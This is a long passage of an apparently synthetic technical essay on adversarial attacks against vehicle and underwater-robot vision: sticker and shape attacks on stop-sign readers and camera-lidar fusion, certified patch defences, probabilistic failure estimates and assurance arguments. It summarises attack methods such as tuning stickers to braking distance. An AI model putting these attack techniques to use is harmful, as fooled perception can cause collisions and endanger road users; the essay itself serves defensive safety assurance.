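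One classifier read a real stop sign with black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in photographs from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. A second classifier, attacked with its own sticker pattern, misread the sign as the attackers intended from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5 per cent of the frames.

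Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves rather than taking them from a car, so they knew every parameter. The first could tell apart only 17 kinds of sign, with 91 per cent accuracy. The researchers also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When the cropping was roughly random, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label only 70 and 60 per cent of the time, although they still gave some wrong label 90 and 100 per cent of the time. In a car, a detector has to find the sign in the full camera image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that another group soon found these stickers did not fool the detectors of the day. However, Eykholt's group extended RP2 to YOLO, a popular detector, within months.

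### From a fooled detector to a car that does not stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether such attacks make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs for five published attack and detector combinations and filmed them from the road, from 45 down to 4 metres away, to measure the detection rate for each stretch of road. In a driving simulator, they then deleted stop-sign detections at random at the measured rates and let the rest of the driving software respond. The attacks hid the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, averaged over distance. No attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

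The car's tracker protected it by following objects from frame to frame, so that one missed detection did not make an object vanish. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, a tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attacked detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames when the sign was between 20 and 15 metres away. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six frames in a row is about one in a million.

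Earlier attackers gave equal weight to every apparent sign size and included distances at which the car could no longer stop. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *Lf*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size *s* is therefore proportional to 1/*s*², so most frames show a small, distant sign. Wang and colleagues weighted sizes by how often they occur, excluded distances too short for stopping, and repeated the test. They reported only cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

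| Attack and detector | Frames in which the sign is hidden, before and after tuning | Runs that cross the stop line after tuning (0% before) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10 per cent figure in the last row required a further adjustment to the pattern. Slower cars are harder to attack because they can stop in a shorter distance, so the sticker has to work at close range.

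The average share of fooled frames does not reliably indicate even which attack is worse. The original RP2 hid the sign in 71 per cent of frames and caused no violations, while the tuned attack on YOLO v5 hid it in 62 per cent and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. An assurance case would therefore be wrong to infer harm to the vehicle from the original RP2's success against the detector, or to treat the tuned attack as milder because it hid the sign in fewer frames.

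The original result of no violations also depended on hard braking. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 20 metres, but at a gentler 3.4 m/s² it needs about 36. With gentle braking, the untuned attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20 per cent of runs under Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent under those of Autoware, another driving system. The simulation may also underestimate violations because it spreads missed detections at random. A real sticker may hide the sign for many frames in a row, which makes a tracker drop it.

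### Four cars on a rooftop

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car. To find out how general such results are, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands on the roof of a car park in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They recreated three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including RP2. Because the cars' own software is secret, they made each attack against two public detectors. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They ran each combination three times.

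The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, and failed every time in the rest. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for attacks transferred between models. However, one of the two successful attacks was RP2, which was more effective against this commercial system than in academic tests, where it had transferred less than 20 per cent of the time.

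Three of the four cars turned out to have an unexpected memory. The testers showed a car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on. The car still treated the sign as being there until it had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. If the approach contains *m* such moments and the attack works at each with probability *q*, independently, then

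P(sign stays hidden) = *q*^*m* and P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

With *q* at one half and five moments, hiding a sign works 3 per cent of the time and making a false one appear works 97 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to one published pair of attacks, for an attacker who does not know the target model. They estimated success rates of 12 per cent for hiding a sign and 64 per cent for making one appear. The independence assumption probably exaggerates the gap, since a pattern that works at 20 metres will often work at 18 too.

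They suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. It can't be the whole reason, because the car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks are at least as plausible an explanation, but nobody outside the manufacturers can check this.

The tests also used few runs and low speeds. When an attack fails in all three of its runs, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is no higher than 63 per cent. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car many chances to detect the sign, so more runs would probably not have changed the result. But having many chances also makes the test easier for the car to pass. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, but less than four seconds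 at 30 mph, so a sticker has to work for much less time at the higher speed.

### What the failed attacks leave open

As with the published defences, passing a test with old attacks is weak evidence that a car is protected. In the simulator study, the driving system passed every test with the original attacks, but attacks tuned to its braking distance made it run the stop sign in every case in the table. None of the rooftop attacks had been tuned to the car being tested, so the 28 failures do little to show that a manufacturer's cars are protected.

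In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to make pictures that look like advertising logos or graffiti but that a car recognises as traffic signs. The attacker can put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The attack worked 97 per cent of the time on the sign readers of two commercial brands. In simulation it caused needless emergency stops in every run, while the older attacks they compared it with caused none. Memory of the kind found on the rooftop would make this attack easier, so a manufacturer that cites memory as a defence against hidden signs also has to count it as a weakness against false ones.

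### A certificate for patches

The certificates in the previous section cover changes that are too small to see and spread over the whole image. A sticker affects only one area but can change that area in any way. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proves robustness against an attacker who knows everything about the defence and may put anything inside one square patch, anywhere in the picture.

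The defence covers parts of the image with blank squares, or masks, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. The masks have to be large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart and the patch is *p* pixels wide, a mask width of *p* + *s* − 1 is enough. For a 32-pixel patch, which covers about 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, a grid of 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, is enough.

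The classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, the defence outputs that label. If they disagree, the defence takes each minority label, keeps its mask in place and adds each mask in the grid in turn as a second mask. It outputs a minority label that stays the same under every second mask. If there is none, it outputs the majority label.

Suppose that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one of the 36 first masks hides the patch, and the resulting image is the same as it would be without the attack. The classifier labels that image correctly, so the 36 answers cannot all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority answer cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct answer is in the minority, it survives,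 because every second mask leaves the label correct once the first mask has hidden the patch. The output is therefore correct whatever the patch contains. Certifying a test image requires checking all 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself.

On ImageNet, the best version labelled 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly and certified 62.1 per cent against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. It took 0.67 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in that time. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3 per cent.

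The guarantee depends on the shape of the attack and no longer applies if the real patch is larger than the assumed one. Two separate patches of 1 per cent each are harder to certify against than one of 2 per cent, and in a smaller test the certified share fell from 63.2 to 45.8 per cent. A certificate for a single patch would not cover the set of stickers used in the original stop-sign attack, a poster over the whole sign or a false sign on a billboard. Like the earlier certificates, this one starts from a clean image with a known label, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim to guarantee individual images on the road. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a masking defence that certifies recovery for images that already contain a patch.

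Traffic signs are hard to defend by masking because speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look identical once a mask covers the digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs and certified at most 4.8 per cent of them. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the figure to 60 per cent. A stop sign may do better than this average, since its shape and colour remain visible around a mask. But 60 per cent is still far too low for a sign reader, and the defended classifier also misreads about 6 per cent of unaltered signs, compared with 0.8 per cent for an undefended one. All the patches in this study were digital.

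### Whether anyone would attack

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations should not pay such a price. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by *z*. Attackers make up a share *p* of all uses, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes only its usual errors. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

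*z* < *Ap*.

In the German sign experiment, *z* is 5.5 points and *A* is 99.2 per cent, so the defence would be worthwhile only if attackers had doctored more than one sign in 18. Raff and colleagues accept that an error under attack may be far more serious than an ordinary one. If it is 100 times as serious, the threshold drops to about one sign in 1,700, which would still mean a great many doctored signs.

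They recommend cheaper measures outside the model. Hand-written rules can limit when the system acts on a prediction, frequent retraining shortens the time an attack keeps working, and random audits put an upper limit on *p*. They also ask whether the attacker has an easier route. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign could steal the sign. Drivers would soon notice that it was missing, though, whereas graffiti that fools only machines may stay up for months.

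Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who use the methods of the research literature. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who computes gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in network intrusion detection, because simple, blind changes to the input are the more likely threat.

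This justifies testing simple attacks as well, but it gives little reason to expect no attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker does not need gradients and can instead try random changes and keep the best. A car owner can do this by printing the changes and testing them on a quiet road.

Past behaviour is also weak evidence about a target that few people have had reason to attack. Most known attackers want money, and a misread stop sign earns them none. Someone might instead want to injure a particular person or discredit a manufacturer, but there may be no earlier cases to count. Such cases could also go unrecorded, because a car that fails to detect a sign has no error to log. An audit of 10,000 encounters that finds no doctored signs shows that fewer than about 0.03 per cent were doctored in that period, but it cannot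 be used to predict the rate once a working sticker pattern circulates. *p* is also an average over all signs, whereas at a doctored junction every passing car is under attack until someone removes the stickers.

Raff and colleagues are probably right about the typical company, but their exceptions include models shipped to users who can take the product apart, and a sign reader in a car is such a model. They also class evasion by attackers with little or partial knowledge of the model as realistic. The rarity of past attacks can help set priorities for a sign reader, but it is not enough to support the evasion branch of the assurance case.

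### Evidence for a realistic claim

A claim about the sign reader should concern what the car does. For example, the manufacturer might claim that a stop sign with up to four stickers, covering at most a tenth of its face, makes the car cross the stop line in fewer than 5 per cent of approaches at up to 35 mph (the figures are invented). The manufacturer would also need a claim about false signs, with a limit on needless emergency stops.

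To support the first claim, testers need access to the network, the tracker settings and the braking distances, because the tuned attacks succeeded by using such information. They can search for the worst stickers in simulation, using detection rates from printed signs filmed on a real road in rain, in low sun and at noon. The simulation should reproduce missed frames in long runs rather than scattering them. Testers should also try random search and simple vandalism such as paint, since these need the least skill.

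The final count must come from a real car, in new runs that were not used to choose the stickers. If the car stops in all of 59 independent runs, the violation rate for that sticker design and those conditions is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 such runs. The rooftop team needed a little over two hours for 42 runs, so at their pace 59 runs would take about three hours and 1,500 runs about 70 hours. Seventy hours of testing is too much for most university groups but manageable for a company about to sell the car.

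A patch certificate could replace some of this testing if it covered several stickers at once and ran fast enough on the car's computer. In the claim, the manufacturer would still have to give the share of images certified as a per-image figure. To derive a figure for whole approaches to a sign, the manufacturer would have to show how often uncertified images of the same sign occur together, because a sign in low sun may be uncertifiable in every frame.

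## An underwater vehicle's failure probability and the worst case

Engineers like failure rates such as the one in the stop-sign claim because they can combine the rates of many parts into a rate for the whole system. Dong and colleagues developed a way to estimate the failure rate of a learned classifier and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle. They designed the method for accidental failures, so it can give a low failure rate for a component that a capable attacker would defeat every time.

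The vehicle inspects underwater equipment such as pipelines and power cables. In the simulation, it follows a route through a water tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. If it mistakes one object for another, it may come too close to the object or hit it.

### From images to a failure probability

The method estimates *λ*, the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong in normal use. It divides the space of possible inputs into *m* small cells and adds up

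*λ* = *w*₁*λ*₁ + *w*₂*λ*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*λ*ₘ,

where *w*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The weights *w*ᵢ describe the operational profile.

Dong and colleagues first demonstrate the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels.

1. They choose cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest two recorded points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells.
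2. They estimate how often each cell occurs by placing a smooth hump of probability on every recorded point and adding up the humps. Cells near many recorded points get a high weight.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count the wrong answers. If a cell contains recorded points with conflicting labels, they assume that the classifier always fails there.
4. They add up the products and carry the uncertainty of each estimate into the total, which gives an upper confidence limit for *λ*.

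This doesn't work directly for the vehicle's camera, because a 256-by-256-pixel image has 196,608 colour values, which would produce far too many cells. For images, a second network therefore compresses each recorded image to a few numbers, eight for this vehicle. Dong and colleagues estimate frequencies in this compressed space, turn the compressed versions back into images and test small random changes to a sample of them. The result is a weighted average of the failure rates around the sampled images.

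### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle's images fall into only three cells. Clear water makes up 0.90 of them and has a failure rate of 0.00001. Dim light makes up 0.09, with a failure rate of 0.0001, and stirred-up silt makes up 0.01, with a failure rate of 0.01. The overall rate is

0.90 × 0.00001 + 0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000118,

or about one error in 8,500 images. Silt is rare but causes 85 per cent of the errors.

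Suppose someone stirs up silt whenever the vehicle approaches a pipe. Every image then falls in the third cell, and the failure probability rises to 0.01, although the classifier hasn't changed. An attacker with more control could search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and reproduce it by painting a pattern on the pipe. If this succeeds, the failure probability is 1, even in clear water. Failing images are a thousand times rarer there, but that only makes the search longer.

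### Assumptions that an attacker can break

The method rests on seven assumptions if the first two below are counted as one, as Dong and colleagues do. It assumes that a minimum distance separates inputs with different labels, that the recorded data reveal this distance, and that each cell therefore has a single correct label. It also assumes that the recorded data represent the operational profile, that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the errors of all the estimates are independent. For images, it further assumes that most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of regions.

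Dong and colleagues discuss where these assumptions may fail even without an attacker. For instance, developers often collect equal numbers of pictures of each object, even when some objects are rare in use. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting the data with expert knowledge and updating the operational profile while the system is in service. This can work for gradual changes, such as a new type of pipe. But an attacker can change the inputs suddenly, and can also choose the failing inputs within a cell, so the inputs are no longer spread evenly across it.

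The treatment of cells without recorded data is a more serious problem. In the square, the method gives such a cell the label that the classifier predicts most often there. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no failures. A backdoor could cause this, since the classifier would give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. The image version tests only regions around recorded pictures. A pipe with an attacker's pattern on it probably resembles none of them, so it has no effect on the estimate.

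### Results, and some doubts about them

The table compares the estimates for five classifiers with their ordinary test errors.

| Classifier | Test error | Estimated *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
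| CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The random changes to the photographs reach 0.1 per colour value, about three times the usual limit in attack research, and the ordinary classifier performs badly under them. With adversarial training, the classifier performs worse on unchanged photographs but much better under this noise.

The figures for digits are suspiciously low, since a classifier that gets 2.4 per cent of new digits wrong can hardly have a failure probability of 0.047 per cent on digits of the same kind. One likely cause is that the image version counts common inputs twice. More of the tested regions come from common inputs, and each of those regions also gets a larger weight. In the three-cell example, if the cells are equally large, this double counting would give an overall rate of about 0.000012, a tenth of the true value, because silt would get almost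 no weight in the average.

The confidence limits also need checking. For the points in the square, the published upper limit is 0.004899, which equals the mean plus 1.96 times the published variance. The method's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.0088. The variance column may actually list standard deviations, but an assessor would have to confirm this.

Dong and colleagues graph the vehicle's failure probability but do not set a limit for it. They suggest basing a limit on the record of human divers and remote operators, but the data are lacking. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability. They also tested a real ground vehicle that reads five kinds of sign, and the same training may have made that system less reliable. Its average precision, a common score for detectors, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images,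 and to 0.52 for one-way signs.

### Three measures of robustness

The failure rate inside a cell is one of several ways to describe how a classifier behaves near a given input.

A classifier has worst-case robustness at an input *x* if it gives the correct label *y* for every input within a distance *γ* of *x*. This property either holds or fails for each *x*, and both robust accuracy and certified accuracy concern it.

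Probabilistic robustness is the share of nearby inputs that the classifier handles correctly:

PR(*x*, *γ*) = P(*f*(*x*′) = *y*),

where *x*′ is a random input within distance *γ* of *x*. The result depends on the distribution that *x*′ comes from. Some definitions ask only that the label stay the same, but a reliability estimate needs the label to be correct.

Reliability under the operational profile is 1 − *λ*. It averages over the inputs that occur in use, each weighted by its frequency.

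Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced the probabilistic measure because a yes-or-no answer does not show how common failures are. To measure very small probabilities, their estimator scores random inputs by how close the network comes to an error, keeps the worst tenth, makes random variations of these that are at least as bad, and repeats. Each round reaches a set of inputs a tenth as probable as the last. They tested it on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions, 172 of which the network can violate. The estimator found violations of all 172, including eight for which ten billion plain random samples found none.

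The estimator therefore works as a search for failures. Dong and colleagues used it to estimate that, for one handwritten digit, a random change of up to 0.3 per pixel has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ of causing an error. Random noise would need more than a billion billion attempts to cause one error. But the estimator apparently found a misclassified image, since it produces such a figure only when it finds one, and its runs on digits took less than half a second on average. An attacker who can run a similar search on the model therefore has a much easier task than one who relies on random noise.

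Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that where there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common such inputs are.

### A network that resists noise and fails under attack

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) turned the measure into a training goal. Its method reduces a network's average error over the worst small share of random changes to each image, whereas adversarial training prepares the network for the worst change. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-10, in per cent of test images, with changes of up to 0.031 per colour value.

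| Training | Correct without changes | Correct under attack | Correct for at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Probabilistic | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

The probabilistically trained network performs best of the three against random changes but worst under attack, so a manufacturer who reported only the last column would choose it.

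Much of the gap arises because images have thousands of dimensions. A random change points almost entirely in directions that hardly affect the classifier's decision, while an attacker uses the full length of the change in the most harmful direction. It follows from Robey and colleagues' analysis that, for a linear classifier with 3,072 colour values as input, as in CIFAR-10, withstanding 99 per cent of the random changes within a given length is no harder than withstanding every change of up to about 4 per cent of that length.

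They defend the method by arguing that adversarial training sacrifices accuracy to guard against very rare events. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the supporting theory that, for some classes of problems, tolerating even a tiny share of failures almost eliminates the loss of ordinary accuracy. Tolerating those failures works well when the changes come from chance, but poorly against an attacker, who will look for them.

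### Which claim each measure can support

| Measure | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Worst-case robustness, with a proof | No change within the stated limit makes the classifier mislabel this input |
| Worst-case robustness, tested by attack | The attacks tried here fail on this share of inputs |
| Probabilistic robustness | Random disturbances of this kind rarely cause an error near this input |
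| Reliability under the operational profile | In normal use, the next input causes an error with at most this probability |

Only the two worst-case claims belong in the evasion branch when the attacker controls the details of the input. Randomised smoothing belongs with them even though it adds random noise, because it uses the noise to prove a worst-case radius.

The wording of research papers can hide these differences. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that an attack fails, but the "attack" is a random change. If a manufacturer copied the phrase into an assurance case, a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about a real attacker.

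### When random changes are the right test

Sensor noise is the clearest case, because a camera in dark water adds random errors to its pixels that do not depend on the classifier's weaknesses. Testers can measure the real camera's noise at several light levels and use that distribution instead of a uniform one. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a simple measure for networks that output numbers. For a given amount of input noise, it estimates an upper limit on the network's mean squared error that holds with high probability, without any knowledge of the network's internals.

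A random test can also suit an attacker who chooses the condition but not the individual pixels, for example by stirring up silt or shining a lamp at the camera. The relevant figure is then the failure rate in the worst condition the attacker can create, 0.01 in the example, not the average over normal use. At a failure rate of 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one error. If the attacker can see which attempts worked and repeat them, the random model no longer fits.

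Recent research has done more to improve the probability estimates than to extend the claims they can support. Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) found no benchmark for comparing the probabilistic measures, and *PRBench* (2025) has since supplied one. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the measure to medical images, where scanner noise may be a more common problem than an attacker. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. This removes sampling error, but the range is valid only if the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

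### Two ways to build the number into an argument

Dong and colleagues start from the claim that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. A hazard study identifies what can go wrong, and a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, is used to set a maximum failure probability for each component. They then split the claim about the object detector into four: it must classify an object correctly when the object first comes into view, locate it, do so in time, and keep track of it.

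The template develops only the claim about classification, which states with a given confidence that *λ* is below the required limit. The four steps of the method support this claim, and each assumption becomes a side-claim that needs its own justification. This is a strength, because an assessor can challenge an assumption such as the operational profile without having to find it in a calculation. Security is a separate part of the argument that the template leaves undeveloped, so the value of *λ* cannot fill that gap, even if the top claim says that the detector is "safe enough".

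Kläs and colleagues also aim for a failure probability, but they start from a direct test on representative images and add terms for what happens in use. In their stop-sign example, the allowance for all use outside the intended scope cuts the acceptable miss rate in testing from 0.002 to about 0.0015. They then suppose a monitor in the car flags 85 of 200 misses. Allowing for chance, they credit it with catching 30 per cent of misses, which raises the acceptable rate to 0.0021. A GPS check that detects most trips abroad raises it further, to 0.0025. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong label may hide a miss, the acceptable rate falls back to 0.0015.

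An attacker can undo the gain from the monitor, because the 30 per cent comes from ordinary misses. If a sticker fools both the classifier and the monitor, the monitor catches none of the resulting misses. Kläs and colleagues see a similar problem with software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They advise against relying on its detection rate in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, but they would still install it as a last line of defence. The same advice seems right for attack detectors, since nobody has a representative sample of future attacks either.

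The two methods also treat unfamiliar inputs differently. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails on inputs outside its scope, whereas the image version of Dong and colleagues' method leaves such inputs out of the average. Kläs and colleagues' approach is safer against attacks.

### Whether a probability can cover an adversary

There are strong practical reasons to use probabilities. Safety standards set a maximum failure rate for functions that run continuously and a maximum failure probability for those that act on demand. A fault tree also needs a number for each component, and showing that an adversarial example exists does not provide one. Nearly every large classifier has adversarial examples, so requiring perfect worst-case robustness would keep almost all of them out of service.

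The objection remains that no stable distribution describes an adversary. Zhao, who also worked on the vehicle study, links worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to safety. This division is sensible, but an attack on the vehicle can cause the same collision as an accidental failure, so the system-level branch of the argument has to combine both kinds of measures.

One way is to adapt the formula that Kläs and colleagues use for inputs outside the scope, allowing for attacks that sometimes fail. If a share *a* of encounters is under attack and such attacks succeed with probability *s*, the overall failure probability is

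(1 − *a*)*λ* + *as*.

Suppose the vehicle can tolerate a failure probability of 0.0002, and *λ* is 0.000118 as in the example. If attackers can only stir up silt, *s* is 0.01, and the vehicle can tolerate attacks in about one in 120 encounters. If they can always find a failing pattern, *s* is 1, and the limit is about one in 12,000.

Adaptive tests can provide evidence about *s* for a stated class of attackers. The value of *a* is a judgement about people. The manufacturer should present it as one, and a named person should accept the risk that it is wrong. The formula covers only the classifier. If the fault tree multiplies the classifier's failure probability by the sonar's, the result is too low when one attack can make both fail.

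For a vehicle that works next to an oil rig, setting *a* to 1 may be wiser than estimating it. The manufacturer would then show that the vehicle still keeps a safe distance when an attacker has prepared every object it sees.

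## Camera and lidar fooled together

A manufacturer that can't show one component is reliable enough can add a second of a different kind. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, and so does a lidar, which maps its surroundings with laser pulses. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one obstacle in a million. The manufacturer also needs far fewer tests. About 3,000 tests of each sensor without a failure show a miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, whereas showing a rate below one in a million directly takes about three million.

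Engineers call this approach diversity. Airbus has used it in flight control software, and several railways in signalling. Many security researchers also regarded it as a general defence for self-driving cars, assuming that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021).

### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

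Earlier attacks fooled one sensor at a time. A sticker, for example, changes the colours a camera records but barely affects a lidar. Cao and colleagues altered an object's shape, because shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of reflected laser points. They started with a computer model of a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car, and used an optimiser to shift points on its surface until neither the camera's network nor the lidar's detected it. They assumed the attacker knows both networks completely.

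The networks came from the driving systems Apollo and Autoware, which combine camera and lidar detections by fixed rules. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, so no such rule could have detected it. In the main test, the object stood seven metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph.

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded road scenes with the object added by computer | Detected in every scene | Both networks missed it in 91 to 100% of scenes |
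| Real lidar on a car, with a 75 cm cube | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Real camera and lidar on a miniature road, with a printed cone | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
| Apollo in a driving simulator at 30 km/h | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The changes moved each point by about 3.4 cm on average, on objects between 1 and 1.6 metres tall. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone generally looked no more suspicious than the original. Random dents of similar size hid the cone from both networks in only 8 per cent of scenes, compared with 100 per cent for the optimised shape. A manufacturer who tested the two sensors on randomly dented cones would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger.

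The physical evidence is weaker than the simulated evidence. Cao and colleagues lost access to the car with the lidar early on, so they never tested both sensors together on a real road. They made the cube to fool an older lidar network, with no camera involved. In the miniature test, the cone stood the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, but a car at 25 mph has to start braking seven metres away. The test shows that both real sensors can miss the same printed object, but not that they would miss it at seven metres. The researchers also left open whether the attack works on systems that use a neural network, instead of rules, to combine the sensors' data.

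They report that objects made for one pair of networks also fooled other pairs about 75 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates how well the attack would work against an unfamiliar car. They built four pairs from two camera networks and two lidar networks, so two thirds of the possible transfers are between pairs that share a network.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later attack, from 2022, that sends false laser signals to the lidar. It defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that combine lidar with a camera, although the attackers did not touch the camera. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, cite objects that disturb camera, lidar and radar together, but find that only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed examine combined sensors. *AdvMTO* (2026) presents objects designed to escape newer detectors that also use earlier frames. A second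 sensor still makes an attack harder, as *Agent-OBJ* (2026), itself an attack paper, states, but this does not give a manufacturer a number to multiply by.

### Why separately built components fail together

Engineers had reason to doubt independence long before these attacks. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

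In a million random tests, six of the programs never failed and even the worst failed less than 1 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had sometimes made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

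The result was controversial, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not make diversity useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

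Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how independent work can lead to joint failures. Let the difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two independently chosen programs then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

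P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of a joint failure if failures are independent. The variance adds to this probability unless all inputs are equally difficult, in which case it is zero.

Suppose that 2 per cent of inputs each defeat either component half the time, and the rest never defeat either. Each component then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.01², or 0.01 per cent. But the variance of the failure probability across inputs is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049, so the actual joint rate is 0.0001 + 0.0049 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, fifty times the rate under independence. The rate is higher because a component fails only on the difficult inputs, where the other component has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

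### Different sensors and chosen inputs

A camera and a lidar differ more than two programs written from one specification, and may struggle with different inputs. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to such cases in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by giving each component its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

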